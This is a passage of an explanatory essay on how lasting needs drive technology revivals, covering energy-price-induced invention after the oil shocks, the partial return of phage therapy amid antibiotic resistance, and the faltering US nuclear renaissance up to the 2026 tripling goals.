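Off-grid sales were too small to get the industry to the size at which panels became cheap. Japan, which had funded solar research since 1974, began subsidizing rooftop systems in 1994. Germany supported 1,000 rooftop systems in the early 1990s, and in 2000 it passed a law that guaranteed owners about 50 euro cents a kilowatt-hour for 20 years. By then governments were supporting solar because of climate policy more than oil, but work begun after the oil shocks had already produced panels they could support on a large scale.

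### What energy prices did to invention

The American economist David Popp used the oil shocks to test Hicks's idea that high prices steer invention. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 and covered 11 technologies. According to *Fueling the innovative process*, these included solar cells, heat pumps, fuel cells and the conversion of coal into liquid fuel.

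Popp dated each granted patent by its application year, which is close to when the research took place. He measured patenting in each field as a share of all domestic patents, so that a general rise or fall in patenting would not look like a response to energy prices. He also used how often later patents cited earlier ones to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors. He then estimated how each field's share changed with energy prices, allowing for the state of knowledge and other influences such as federal research money.

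The long-run elasticity was 0.354, so a lasting 10 percent rise in energy prices increased a field's share of patents by about 3.5 percent, and a doubling would raise it by 28 percent. The response was fairly quick. In the model, inventors base their expectations on past prices, and each year's price counts 0.829 times as much as the next year's, so about 60 percent of the full effect arrives within five years.

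Solar patenting responded far more strongly than this average. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, counts 10 solar patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. At the estimated elasticity, even a tripling of energy prices would have raised patenting by less than 50%. Most of the jump therefore probably had causes other than price, such as federal research money, public excitement or how few people had worked on solar energy before.

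Patenting in most of the technologies also peaked early, in the late 1970s, though energy prices rose until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, because later inventors cited the newer patents less often, which suggests that the easier discoveries had already been made. The draft version, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (1999), rejects weakening political support as the cause because the decline began under President Carter, when support for energy research was at its highest.

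This is good evidence that high prices produce inventions, but much weaker evidence that the inventions get used. Popp warns that a patent does not show that anyone adopted the invention, and that most patents have little commercial value. The 11 technologies do not include wind turbines or fuel ethanol, and the draft counted only American inventors, so it would have missed Danish mechanics even if it had covered wind. In other work, on 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp does connect patents to use, and attributes about a third of the change in energy consumption after a price change to new technology. But that work covers how factories save energy, which they have some reason to do at any price. It does not show whether a new source of energy can outlast an oil shock.

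### Which revivals outlasted cheap oil

The table compares these programs with the reactors and synthetic fuel plants of the same period. Lead times and sizes are approximate.

| Program | Lead time | Unit size | Did cost fall? | Who still paid after 1986 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French reactors | 6 years | 900 megawatts or more | No | EDF, with state backing | Fleet finished, then few orders |
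| American reactors | 5 to over 10 years | 1,000 megawatts | No, it rose | Electricity customers, for plants already begun | Many finished, but none ordered in 1974–1978 |
| American synthetic fuel | 5 years or more | Tens of thousands of barrels a day | No | Almost nobody | Very little built |
| Brazilian blended ethanol | 1 to 2 years | One distillery | Yes, gradually | Drivers, through the required blend | Continued throughout |
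| Brazilian ethanol-only cars | 1 year | One car | Not enough to matter | Few buyers after 1989 | Collapsed; flex-fuel cars took over from 2003 |
| Danish wind | Around a year | 10 kilowatts, later several hundred | Yes | Cooperatives, farmers and utilities | Grew into an export industry |
| Californian wind | 1 to 2 years | Mostly under 100 kilowatts | Less than expected | Utilities, under existing contracts | Good sites kept running, with little growth |
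| Solar cells | Months | One panel | Yes, by about 90 percent | Off-grid buyers, later Japan and Germany | Small until about 2000, then rapid growth |

Falling costs explain the survival of solar cells and Danish wind power well, but not that of French reactors, which kept running without getting cheaper to build. The explanation is also partly circular, because costs fell as makers kept producing, and they could keep producing only if somebody bought the product while it was still too expensive.

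A legal commitment can provide that buyer, as the required blend did for ethanol and ten-year contracts did for Californian wind farms, though only for turbines that investors had already bought. Congress withdrew its commitment to synthetic fuel in 1986, when it closed the federal Synthetic Fuels Corporation. A commitment also has to cover the right risk. Brazil promised drivers cheap ethanol but did not ensure that filling stations would have it in stock.

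Solar makers managed for years without much of a commitment because buoys and relay stations gave them a niche, a small market where solar was already the best choice. Reactors and synthetic fuel plants had no such niche, because nobody needed a much smaller version at a much higher price.

Support from an organized constituency is the hardest explanation to judge. Sugar producers helped create Proálcool, and Danish turbine owners had good reason to defend the prices their cooperatives received. Californian wind investors had less reason to stay once they had claimed their tax credits. But synthetic fuel failed even though large energy companies backed it. Sugar producers were also unreliable allies, since they helped cause the 1989 ethanol shortage by selling sugar instead.

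Small units with short lead times seem to have helped too, because manufacturers could correct mistakes in the next model. But California's wind industry also used small units, and it still stalled when buyers lost their subsidy.

The table's eight rows are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Four factors that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. The rows also aren't independent, because Danish turbine makers grew by selling to California, and flex-fuel cars used pumps that Brazil had installed for ethanol-only cars. The table also omits 1970s energy projects that failed too early for anyone to write their history.

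## Antibiotic resistance and the partial return of phage therapy

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors used them as medicine before antibiotics existed, and most of the world then gave them up. Antibiotic resistance has made them attractive again. This need has built up over decades, whereas the need that followed the oil embargo had a clear starting date. Phage therapy has come back just as gradually, and for very few patients.

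### How phages kill bacteria

A phage has proteins, often at the end of a tail, that fit particular molecules on the surface of a bacterium. Once attached, the phage injects its genes, and the bacterium's machinery makes new phages until the cell bursts. The new phages infect neighboring cells. Some phages can lie dormant in a bacterium's DNA, so doctors prefer lytic phages, which always burst the cell.

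If each burst releases 100 phages, one phage becomes a million after three rounds. A dose of phages can therefore grow at the site of the infection, unlike a dose of any antibiotic, but only where the phages meet enough bacteria they can infect.

Most phages infect only one species of bacteria, and often only some strains of it, so they spare the harmless gut bacteria that many antibiotics kill. But a phage that cured one patient may do nothing for the next patient with the same disease. Clinicians have to look for a match in existing collections and then in environmental samples, as TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026) explains. IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?* puts the search at weeks or months, and a patient with sepsis may have only days.

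Makers try to avoid the search by mixing several phages into a cocktail. Suppose, for illustration, that each phage kills 20 percent of the strains of a species, independently of the others. The chance that a mixture of n phages contains at least one that works is

1 − 0.8ⁿ,

or about 93 percent for 12 phages. But on average only 2.4 of the 12 can infect a given patient's strain, so about four-fifths of the dose is useless to that patient. Real coverage is lower if several of the phages attach to the same surface molecule, because a bacterium without that molecule escapes them all.

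### From Paris to Tbilisi

The English bacteriologist Frederick Twort discovered phages in 1915. Félix d'Hérelle, a microbiologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, described them independently two years later and first treated patients with them in 1919. Doctors in many countries copied him, and drug companies sold phages for boils, dysentery and other infections. But manufacturers could not reliably purify or measure the contents of their products, and hardly anyone compared treated patients with untreated ones. A review for the American Medical Association in 1934 found most of the evidence contradictory.

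Antibiotics then removed the reason to settle the question. One drug worked against many bacterial species, so a doctor could start treatment before knowing which one was responsible. In *Efficacy and tolerability of a cocktail of bacteriophages to treat burn wounds*, Jault, Leclerc and colleagues attribute the near-abandonment of phages to this ease of use. Phages had lost to a better product, although nobody had banned them or shown that they were useless.

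Phage therapy continued in Poland and the Soviet Union, especially at what is now the Eliava Institute in Tbilisi, Georgia. Jault and colleagues knew of no studies from Georgia, Poland or Russia that met current standards, though they acknowledge some may exist in Russian. The eastern programs therefore preserved phage collections and practical skill more than proof that the treatment worked, but both the collections and the skill were later useful. Pirnay, Djebara and colleagues (2024) report in *Personalized bacteriophage therapy outcomes for 100 consecutive cases* that a Belgian group, which began treating patients in 2008, based its protocols on the Eliava Institute's experience and on old instructions from Soviet ministries. Danish turbine makers had likewise started from an older machine that had fallen out of use because oil was cheap.

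### Deaths from resistant infections

Journalists often confuse two ways of counting deaths from drug-resistant infections. A death is attributable to resistance if the patient would have survived the same infection had the drugs worked, and associated with resistance if the patient would have survived without the infection. The associated total therefore includes all the attributable deaths, plus deaths from resistant infections that would have been fatal even if the drugs had worked. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) wrongly adds the two together, reporting "more than one million" deaths and 4.7 million "others".

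The latest global estimates come from Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*.

| Year | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (estimate) | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

More than 39 million deaths attributable to antimicrobial resistance are forecast from 2025 to 2050, according to CIDRAP's *Study forecasts more than 39 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance by 2050*. These figures come from a model, which also produces estimates for countries that have no data. For 2050 alone, the range is 1.56 to 2.26 million attributable deaths.

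The forecast implies that deaths from antibiotic resistance will grow by about 1.8 percent a year between 2021 and 2050, whereas the price of oil quadrupled within a few months in the 1970s. From 1990 to 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by over 80 percent among people aged 70 and older. Jean-Pierre Nyemazi of the World Health Organization (WHO), quoted in The Straits Times, contrasts Covid-19, "which was very visible", with resistant infections that have killed people for years without causing alarm.

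Phage therapy also competes for funding with other ways of saving the same people. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better treatment of severe infections and wider access to existing antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, while new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes many of the most resistant species, could prevent 11.1 million. A health ministry with a limited budget has good reason to spend on ordinary hospital care first.

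### Burn wounds, a rescue and a hundred Belgian cases

Jault and colleagues describe PhagoBurn, the first trial to test a phage cocktail made to drug regulators' standards. Work began in 2010, and the first patient entered in July 2015. A French company isolated 12 phages from hospital sewage, all active against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of infected burns. Doctors at nine burn centers in France and Belgium planned to recruit 125 patients but enrolled only 27. They randomly assigned each patient to a daily dressing soaked in the cocktail or to the standard silver cream, and measured how long it took for swabs to show a large and lasting fall in bacteria.

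The median was 144 hours with phages and 47 hours with the cream. The organizers stopped the trial in January 2017 because the phages were not working well enough. They then discovered that the cocktail had lost strength after manufacture, so patients had received about 100 phages per milliliter instead of the intended million. The bacteria from patients whose treatment failed were resistant to phages at such low doses.

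PhagoBurn is therefore weak evidence about whether a full dose would have worked. But the loss of strength was a failure of the product. The makers had checked the shelf life of two single-phage preparations beforehand, but not that of the mixture that patients would receive. The consortium claims in its report on the EU research database CORDIS that the phages "significantly decreased the pathogen load in burn wounds". They may have done so, but the silver cream worked about three times as fast.

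While PhagoBurn was struggling to find patients, one case in California did more for the reputation of phages. Tom Patterson, a 68-year-old professor with diabetes and an inflamed, dying pancreas, had an *Acinetobacter baumannii* infection that no available antibiotic could control. According to *Phage Therapy Enhanced by Using Engineered Bacteriophages*, a 2026 review, he got worse for over four months and his organs began to fail. Researchers at the US Navy and Texas A&M University found nine phages that killed his strain in the laboratory. In 2016 his doctors put them into his bloodstream and the infected cavities in his abdomen, and he recovered. The University of California, San Diego, where he was treated, later set up a phage center called IPATH, which *Current status of bacteriophage therapy for severe bacterial infections* credits with starting wide clinical use in the United States.

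One recovery cannot show how often phages work, because doctors are more likely to publish successes than failures. To limit this bias, Pirnay and colleagues reported all of the first 100 patients their Belgian group helped to treat, from 2008 to April 2022. The patients had 114 infections and were in 35 hospitals in 12 countries. Standard antibiotics had already failed for most of them. The group chose from 26 phages and six phage cocktails, and sometimes grew a phage on the patient's own bacteria until it killed those bacteria more effectively.

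Doctors reported improvement in 77.2 percent of the infections and elimination of the target bacteria in 61.3 percent. The odds of elimination were 70 percent lower when the patient took no antibiotics alongside the phages. The bacteria became resistant to the phages in seven of the 16 patients tested for resistance, and the immune system neutralized the phages in five of 13.

Counting everyone removes the bias toward published successes, but these patients had no comparison group. Many also took antibiotics, and some might have recovered on those alone. Another 2026 review, *The Therapeutic Potential of Phages in Multi-Drug Resistance Infections and Future Directions*, makes the same objection to a series of *Pseudomonas* cases, in which the effects of the phages and the antibiotics can't be separated. The Belgian figures show that treatment with matched phages is feasible and fairly safe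 in very ill people, but not how many of the 100 would have done just as well without it.

### The first encouraging controlled trial

Better evidence came in October 2025 from a trial called diSArm. It tested AP-SA02, a phage cocktail from the California company Armata Pharmaceuticals, on complicated *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infections. All 42 patients received the best available antibiotics; 29 also received phages by drip, and 13 a placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors who judged the outcome knew who had received which.

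On day 12, doctors at the hospitals judged that 21 of 24 phage patients (88 percent) were responding to treatment, compared with seven of 12 (58 percent) on placebo. These figures come from *Dr. Loren Miller Presents Oral Late Breaker at IDWeek 2025* (2025), published by the lead investigator's own institution, The Lundquist Institute. Four weeks after the antibiotics ended, none of the phage patients had relapsed or failed to respond, compared with a quarter of the placebo group.

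The result is promising but fragile. The placebo group was so small that a quarter of it is at most three people. The day-12 percentages leave out six of the 42 patients, although the institute calls the analysis "intent-to-treat", which normally means counting everyone. The reported p-value is 0.047, so a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in 20 if the phages made no difference. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

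AP-SA02 is a fixed cocktail, the same for every patient. Pirnay and colleagues note that researchers often blame fixed products for the disappointing results of earlier trials, but the diSArm trial is some evidence against that explanation. A fixed mixture may cover *S. aureus* well enough but not more varied species. PhagoBurn cannot show whether its fixed product was to blame, because the dose was so low that even perfectly matched phages might have failed.

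### Phage products in 2026

Armata has advanced furthest. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that the diSArm data supported a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, and Armata Pharmaceuticals (2026) claims to be the first phage company to reach that point. By mid-2026 it had submitted the full protocol and planned to start the trial in the second half of the year, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Armata Advances AP-SA02 Toward Phase 3 Bacteremia Trial*. In September Armata Pharmaceuticals announced that the FDA had named the product a Breakthrough Therapy, a status that speeds up review but does not lower the standard for approval. The trial must show that antibiotics plus phages work better than antibiotics alone. It is expected to take three to four years, according to Naval Medical Research Command's *NMRC Advances Bacteriophage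 Therapy to Phase 3 Clinical Trial*.

The Danish company SNIPR is developing SNIPR001, a set of phages that also carry CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. It is meant to clear *E. coli* from the guts of cancer patients undergoing stem cell transplants before the bacteria can reach their blood. SNIPR (2026) reported in March that the product appeared safe in a placebo-controlled trial on healthy volunteers. The largest reduction in *E. coli* relative to placebo was 78 percent, but this was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to test for a reduction. The company enrolled its first Phase 2 patient in September and expects results from 66 patients in the second half of 2027.

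Two other phage treatments are at an earlier stage. MicrobiotiX's treatment for pneumonia passed its first safety review, 72 hours after dosing, in South Korea's first approved phage trial (The Biotech Times, *MicrobiotiX clears sentinel cohort in first phage trial for pneumonia*, 2026). The Portuguese company Technophage has permission to start a first trial of its phage cocktail in Portugal and the Netherlands (BioWorld, *Technophage’s bacteriophage cocktail cleared for clinic*, 2026).

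The Israeli company BiomX shows how easily a phage therapy program can fail, and that investors can meet other needs more profitably. Several people with cystic fibrosis had adverse events in its trial of BX004, an inhaled phage treatment. The trial's safety monitors recommended other doses or methods, which the company could not afford, so it ended the program in late 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Phage-focused BiomX resets after adverse events derail pipeline*. Its main subsidiary became insolvent. In March 2026 BiomX (2026) told stockholders that it was looking at sectors with "strong global demand", including defense, and in September it announced a new name, Tessera Defense and Homeland Security.

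### How patients get phages outside trials

No phage product has full approval in the United States or the European Union, so nearly all patients there who receive phages outside a trial need an exception. This is usually compassionate use, which lets a doctor give an unapproved treatment to someone with a serious illness and no good alternative. In the United States, the doctor applies to the FDA for each patient, whereas an emergency use authorization can cover a whole population.

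A kidney transplant recipient in San Diego received SNIPR001 this way, with antibiotics, for a rare *E. coli* disease. According to SNIPR, the mass in the patient's abdomen shrank by 89 percent in a year. In October 2026 the San Francisco company Radical Numerics announced that a patient had received phages whose tail fibers its AI model had redesigned, after the infection had resisted every available natural phage. The redesigned phages killed the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but according to TechRadar, the company has not disclosed what happened to the patient. If the method works, it could shorten the search for a matching phage, though doctors would still have to wait for someone to make and test it.

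Belgium has a more regular route, the magistral preparation, which is a medicine that a pharmacist makes up for a named patient on a doctor's prescription. The Queen Astrid Military Hospital in Brussels produces the phages, and Sciensano, a public health institute, checks each batch for strength, contamination and genetic identity against a national standard. Each new phage does not need its own clinical trial. A patient can have a suitable phage immediately if it is in stock, but a fresh batch takes the hospital about three weeks to make.

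Other countries have begun to write their own rules. France's regulator authorized its first phage treatments as PhagoBurn was ending. The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, has since adopted a chapter on phages, and Britain's medicines regulator issued guidance in 2025. These documents clarify how to produce phages properly, but they do not provide evidence that the treatment works.

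Even the Belgian route reaches few people. From 2008 to April 2022 the hospital received 1,066 requests and treated 100 patients, or 9.4 percent. Pirnay and colleagues report a closer look at 260 requests from 2013 to 2018:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| No phages in the collection for that species | 124 |
| Applicant did not send further information | 70 |
| Another treatment seemed better | 46 |
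| Treated | 15 |
| Phages in the collection did not kill the patient's strain | 5 |

The largest obstacle was therefore an incomplete phage collection, which money and time can fix. In those five years, 5.8 percent of requests led to treatment, compared with 9.4 percent over the whole period. The Belgian group attributes the higher figure to its growing stock of phages. Patients without alternatives give phage therapy a small market in which it can improve, much as buoys and relay stations kept solar makers in business. But improvement is slow because that market was only 100 people in 14 years.

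### Why the return is partial

The 1970s energy projects often took longer to build than the shock lasted. Phage therapy avoids this problem because resistance will still exist in 2050. The benefit (B) in the decision rule lasts long enough, but it is too small for any one product because the deaths that Naghavi and colleagues count are spread across 22 pathogens and 11 kinds of infection. Methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) accounts for about 130,000 of the 1.14 million attributable deaths, and most phages would work against only some strains of any species.

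The cost per patient depends heavily on how many people can use the product. Suppose getting a phage through trials costs $50 million and the maker sells it for ten years. To recover the cost of the trials, the maker needs $500 from each patient if the phage suits 10,000 people a year, but $100,000 from each if it suits only 50. The Belgian system avoids most of this cost by testing the quality of each phage and leaving the doctor to judge whether it will help.

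Ordinary antibiotics have a milder version of the same problem. Doctors save a new one for infections that resist the old ones, so it sells poorly. The need for new antibiotics grew, but the number of antimicrobial projects at the large companies covered by a 2026 industry benchmark fell from 92 in 2021 to 60, according to Sabiiti (2026) in *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa*. This fits Hicks's theory only because the people who need the drugs are not the ones who would have to pay to develop them.

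Phage developers therefore rely on backers with goals other than sales. The US Department of Defense put $26.2 million into the early trials of AP-SA02 because resistant infections keep troops off duty. SNIPR's funders include CARB-X, a partnership that uses government and charity money to fund new antibacterials.

Regulators also approve defined products, but a matched phage mixture differs for each patient. In PhagoBurn, regulators treated each of the 12 phages as a separate drug. If they did the same for matched mixtures, replacing a phage that no longer works could mean repeating part of the approval process. Researchers could instead test the method of matching phages to patients. They would find a matching phage for each patient, then randomly assign half the patients to receive it with antibiotics and the other half to receive antibiotics alone. The trial would need a large phage collection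 and enough patients who could safely wait for a match, which would rule out the sickest.

Some of the old objections now have answers. PhagoBurn showed that a company can make phages to modern standards of purity, though not yet that every mixture stays potent in storage. Phage therapy looks safe on the whole. There were 15 adverse events among the 100 Belgian patients, and the group suspected that seven of them, all non-serious, were reactions to the phages. The trouble with BX004 is a reason not to extend that finding to every phage and delivery method.

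The objection from 1934, that nobody has shown how well phages work, still holds for nearly every infection. Compassionate use lets doctors treat individual patients despite it, which is reasonable when the alternative is probably death. But treatments without a comparison group add little evidence, so doctors can continue this way for decades without answering the objection. Armata's Phase 3 trial could answer it for *S. aureus* in the blood by about 2030. Patients with resistant *Acinetobacter*, like Patterson, would still need someone to find them a phage.

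## Climate goals and the nuclear revival that faltered, 2001–2023

Climate change, like antibiotic resistance, has created a need that has grown for decades without a single event that forced governments to meet it. In the 2000s, many people still expected this need to revive nuclear power, because reactors emit no carbon dioxide while running and natural gas had become expensive. The industry and the press called the expected revival the nuclear renaissance. In the United States, it led to two new reactors, which opened about seven years late. Climate policy helped reactors that were already running more than it helped new ones.

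### Federal incentives and cheap gas

In May 2001 a task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney recommended more nuclear power, and Congress approved subsidies for new reactors in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The act offered them a tax credit of 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for eight years, worth up to $1 billion for a 1,000-megawatt plant. It also offered federal loan guarantees for up to 80 percent of a project's cost and insurance against delays caused by regulators or lawsuits.

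Licensing had changed too. In the 1970s a utility needed one license to build a reactor and another to run it, so it could finish a plant and then fail to get permission to open it. A new combined license covered both steps. From 2007 to 2009 companies applied for combined licenses for 28 reactors. The NRC eventually licensed 14, and the owners finished two. Another reactor, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, opened between 2001 and 2023, but its construction had begun during the 1970s boom.

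Heatmap's *Trump's Nuclear Dream Only Works in a Few Places* blames the idle sites on cheap gas and the industry's own instability. Drillers had learned to extract gas from shale, and the average American gas price fell from $8.86 per million British thermal units (BTU) in 2008 to $2.75 in 2012. An efficient gas plant burns about 7,000 BTU per kilowatt-hour, so its fuel cost dropped from 6.2 cents to 1.9 cents. Offsetting that drop would have required charging gas plants about $115 per metric ton of carbon dioxide. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have put a price on emissions, but the Senate never voted on it.

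The 2008 recession also cut demand. Americans used barely more electricity in 2019 than in 2007, so utilities had little need for new plants of any kind.

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. As with Three Mile Island, nuclear power's decline in the United States had started before the accident. Constellation, for example, had given up on a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland the previous October. Fukushima set nuclear power back more in other countries. Poberejsky and Gex recount that Germany canceled the life extensions of its reactors within three days and that Japan soon suspended all 54 of its own. They also note that the Onagawa plant, closer to the epicenter, shut down safely behind a higher sea wall. That suggests a failure of protection specific to Fukushima, but it did not reassure the German government.

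### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

Two projects went ahead, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia and V.C. Summer 2 and 3 in South Carolina. Both used the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor of about 1,100 megawatts that can cool itself for three days without outside power. This feature addressed much of the safety concern that followed Fukushima, but nobody had yet finished building an AP1000.

| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | V.C. Summer 2 and 3 |
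|---|---|---|
| Early cost estimate | About $14 billion | About $9.8 billion |
| Planned opening | 2016 and 2017 | 2016 and 2019 |
| Spent | About $35 billion | About $9 billion |
| Outcome | Opened July 2023 and April 2024 | Abandoned July 2017 |

Westinghouse sold the reactors before it had finished the detailed construction drawings. A combined license makes this expensive, because the builder has to follow the licensed design and ask the NRC to amend the license before making any important change. In 2012, inspectors found that the steel reinforcement for Vogtle's foundation did not match that design, and the mismatch delayed the first concrete pour. Vogtle went through almost 200 license amendments, according to Heatmap. The combined license had removed the risk that a finished plant could not open, but it worked best for a design that builders had already used.

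The builders were also out of practice. Nobody had started building a reactor in the United States since the 1970s, so few suppliers or supervisors had experience with nuclear quality rules. The AP1000 was supposed to save money because workers would assemble it on site from large factory-made modules, but the factory in Louisiana delivered many of them late, with faulty welds or missing paperwork. The lead construction firm changed repeatedly. As late as 2021, workers at Vogtle had to redo electrical cables they had installed incorrectly, and each year of delay added interest and wages.

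Westinghouse had promised to absorb many of the extra costs, which drove it into bankruptcy in March 2017. Summer's owners, the utility SCE&G and the state-owned Santee Cooper, then had to decide whether to pay for the rest of the construction themselves. Santee Cooper estimated a total cost of about $25 billion, of which $9 billion was already spent. The remaining $16 billion came to about $7,200 per kilowatt, compared with around $1,000 for a new gas plant, so the owners stopped construction.

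State law had let SCE&G charge customers for financing during construction, and customers had paid about $2 billion by then for reactors that never produced electricity. In early 2016, before the public knew of the trouble, Bechtel, an outside engineering firm, had reviewed the project and told the owners that the design was incomplete and the schedule unrealistic. The chief executive of SCE&G's parent company later went to prison for fraud.

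Vogtle's owners faced similar economics but kept building. Georgia's regulators let the main owner, Georgia Power, keep charging customers for the project, the federal government guaranteed about $12 billion in loans, and Congress lifted a deadline that would have cost the plant its tax credit. As in France in the 1970s, the project survived because its backers kept paying after the original case for it had weakened.

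The finished reactors cost about $15,700 per kilowatt. Repaying that over 60 years at 7 percent interest costs about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting fuel or staff. A second pair would probably be cheaper, since the drawings now exist and some workers have experience building the first. But no utility ordered one in time to keep the workforce together. Heatmap reports that a new project would have to rebuild its workforce and supply chain even at a licensed site. Duke Energy, which holds a license for two AP1000s in South Carolina, told regulators in 2025 that the reactors would take 13 to 14 years from the decision to go ahead.

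Reactor projects outside the United States also ran into trouble. Construction of Finland's Olkiluoto 3, a French-designed reactor, began in 2005. It was due to open in 2009 but didn't enter regular service until 2023.

### Keeping old reactors open

While Vogtle was under construction, American utilities closed 13 reactors, several because cheap gas had made them unprofitable. Saving such plants required only enough money to cover the gap between their running costs and the price of power, with no new design or construction crew.

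New York began buying zero-emission credits from its struggling nuclear plants in 2017, initially at $17.48 per megawatt-hour. The state based the price on a federal estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide. If a gas plant would otherwise have produced the power, New York was paying about $47 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided. Illinois and New Jersey passed similar laws. Pennsylvania did not, and its Three Mile Island Unit 1 closed.

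Owners of nuclear plants had a strong incentive to exaggerate how close the plants were to closing. In Ohio, the utility FirstEnergy paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state House, who pushed through a nuclear subsidy in 2019. He went to prison for his role in the scheme, and the legislature repealed the subsidy.

Congress made support national in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Its production credit for existing reactors runs from 2024 through 2032 and pays up to $15 per megawatt-hour. If a plant earns r dollars per megawatt-hour, with r between 25 and 43.75, and meets the act's wage rules, the credit is

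15 − 0.8 × (r − 25).

A plant that earns $30 therefore gets another $11, for a total of $41, and one that earns $43.75 gets nothing. The formula works as a price floor, and taxpayers pay little when power is expensive. A separate program, the Civil Nuclear Credit, set aside $6 billion in 2021 for reactors at risk of closing.

The first award from that program, up to $1.1 billion, went to Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant that supplies about 9 percent of California's electricity. In 2016 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had agreed with unions and environmental groups to close the reactors in 2024 and 2025. Climate change was already a familiar argument for keeping the plant open, but it did not prevail.

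During a heat wave in August 2020, the grid operator cut off hundreds of thousands of customers on two evenings because it was short of power after sunset. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had supported the closure, began to reconsider in 2022, when officials feared more blackouts and federal money had become available. That September, as another heat wave began, the legislature voted to keep the reactors open until 2029 and 2030 and to lend the owner up to $1.4 billion. Days later, demand broke the state record, and the grid narrowly avoided blackouts.

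Diablo Canyon still sits near earthquake faults, stores its spent fuel on site, and kills fish larvae in the seawater it draws in. The legislature judged that reliable power outweighed these objections, but only for five years. It also kept a 1976 law that bars new reactors until the country has a way to dispose of their waste. The fear of blackouts may not last, because California's battery capacity grew from about 770 megawatts in 2019 to more than 15,000 in 2025.

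### The pledge to triple nuclear capacity

At COP28, the United Nations climate conference in Dubai, 22 countries launched a declaration on December 2, 2023 that set a goal of tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Ya Libnan's *At COP28, countries launch declaration to triple nuclear energy capacity by 2050* (2023) lists the United States, France, Britain and Japan among them. By November 2026, 39 countries had joined, including China, according to World Nuclear News' *Industry urges nuclear recognition in COP31's 35-by-35 pledge* (2026). More than a third of them had no operating reactor. Révolution Énergétique's *Ces 38 pays vont tripler leur capacité de production électrique nucléaire* points out that the declaration contains no policy commitments or timetable.

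MeteoWeb's *COP29, salgono a 31 i Paesi che vogliono triplicare la produzione* (2024) puts nuclear capacity in 2020 at about 375 gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 megawatts, or roughly one large reactor. Tripling that capacity would bring it to about 1,125 GW. If idle reactors are included, the starting figure is higher and the goal is nearer 1,250 GW. Meeting either goal would require a net gain of 30 to 33 GW every year from 2026 to 2050, about as much as builders added in the record years of the mid-1980s.

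The net gain in nuclear capacity in 2025 was roughly zero. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* counts 3 GW opened and 3 GW retired, which left 420 GW. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey skeptical of the industry, counts one more opening, with 4.4 GW of new reactors and 2.8 GW of closures, according to RenewEconomy's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*. But the survey excludes reactors in long outages, and its final figure for operating capacity is 368.6 GW, down 0.5 GW, according to Yeniçağ's *Güneş ve rüzgâr enerjisi küresel elektrik üretiminde nükleeri geride bıraktı*.

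Construction has picked up. World Nuclear News reports that 88 GW is under way, and the IEA says about half of the world's construction is in China. If all 88 GW opened by the end of 2035, that would still add only about 9 GW a year. The *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026), from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, estimates that construction starts must reach about six times the current rate by the mid-2030s. National targets add up to 1,457 GW, which is more than enough, but 559 GW of that has no identified project. The total also assumes that 230 GW of today's reactors will run for 60 to 80 years. If they closed at 60, builders would have to add another 9 GW a year.

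The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, has raised its projections for nuclear power six years in a row. Its high case now reaches 1,045 GW in 2050 and 1,284 GW in 2060, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构连续第六年上调全球核电增长预期* (2026), so even the high case triples capacity several years late. The high case also relies on small modular reactors (SMRs), which manufacturers hope to produce in series. Hunt (2026), in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*, calculates that it needs about 1,000 of them, but the IEA lists only two in operation, one in China and one in Russia.

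China is the main exception to the stagnation. It opened 53 reactors from 2006 to 2025 and closed none, while the rest of the world lost a net 55, according to Status Report figures cited in LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія*. China kept its crews and factories busy by building one reactor after another. The Zhangzhou 2 reactor took 62 months to build.

### Reactors against renewables with storage

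The best climate argument for nuclear power is that it is firm, meaning it runs regardless of the weather. A typical four-hour battery that delivers 1 gigawatt stores 4 gigawatt-hours, which works well for a summer evening. Replacing 1 gigawatt of missing wind and solar power for a dark, still week takes 168 gigawatt-hours, or 42 such batteries. Long transmission lines, hydropower and rarely used gas plants can cover some of that gap, but the cost rises as a country tries to eliminate its last emissions.

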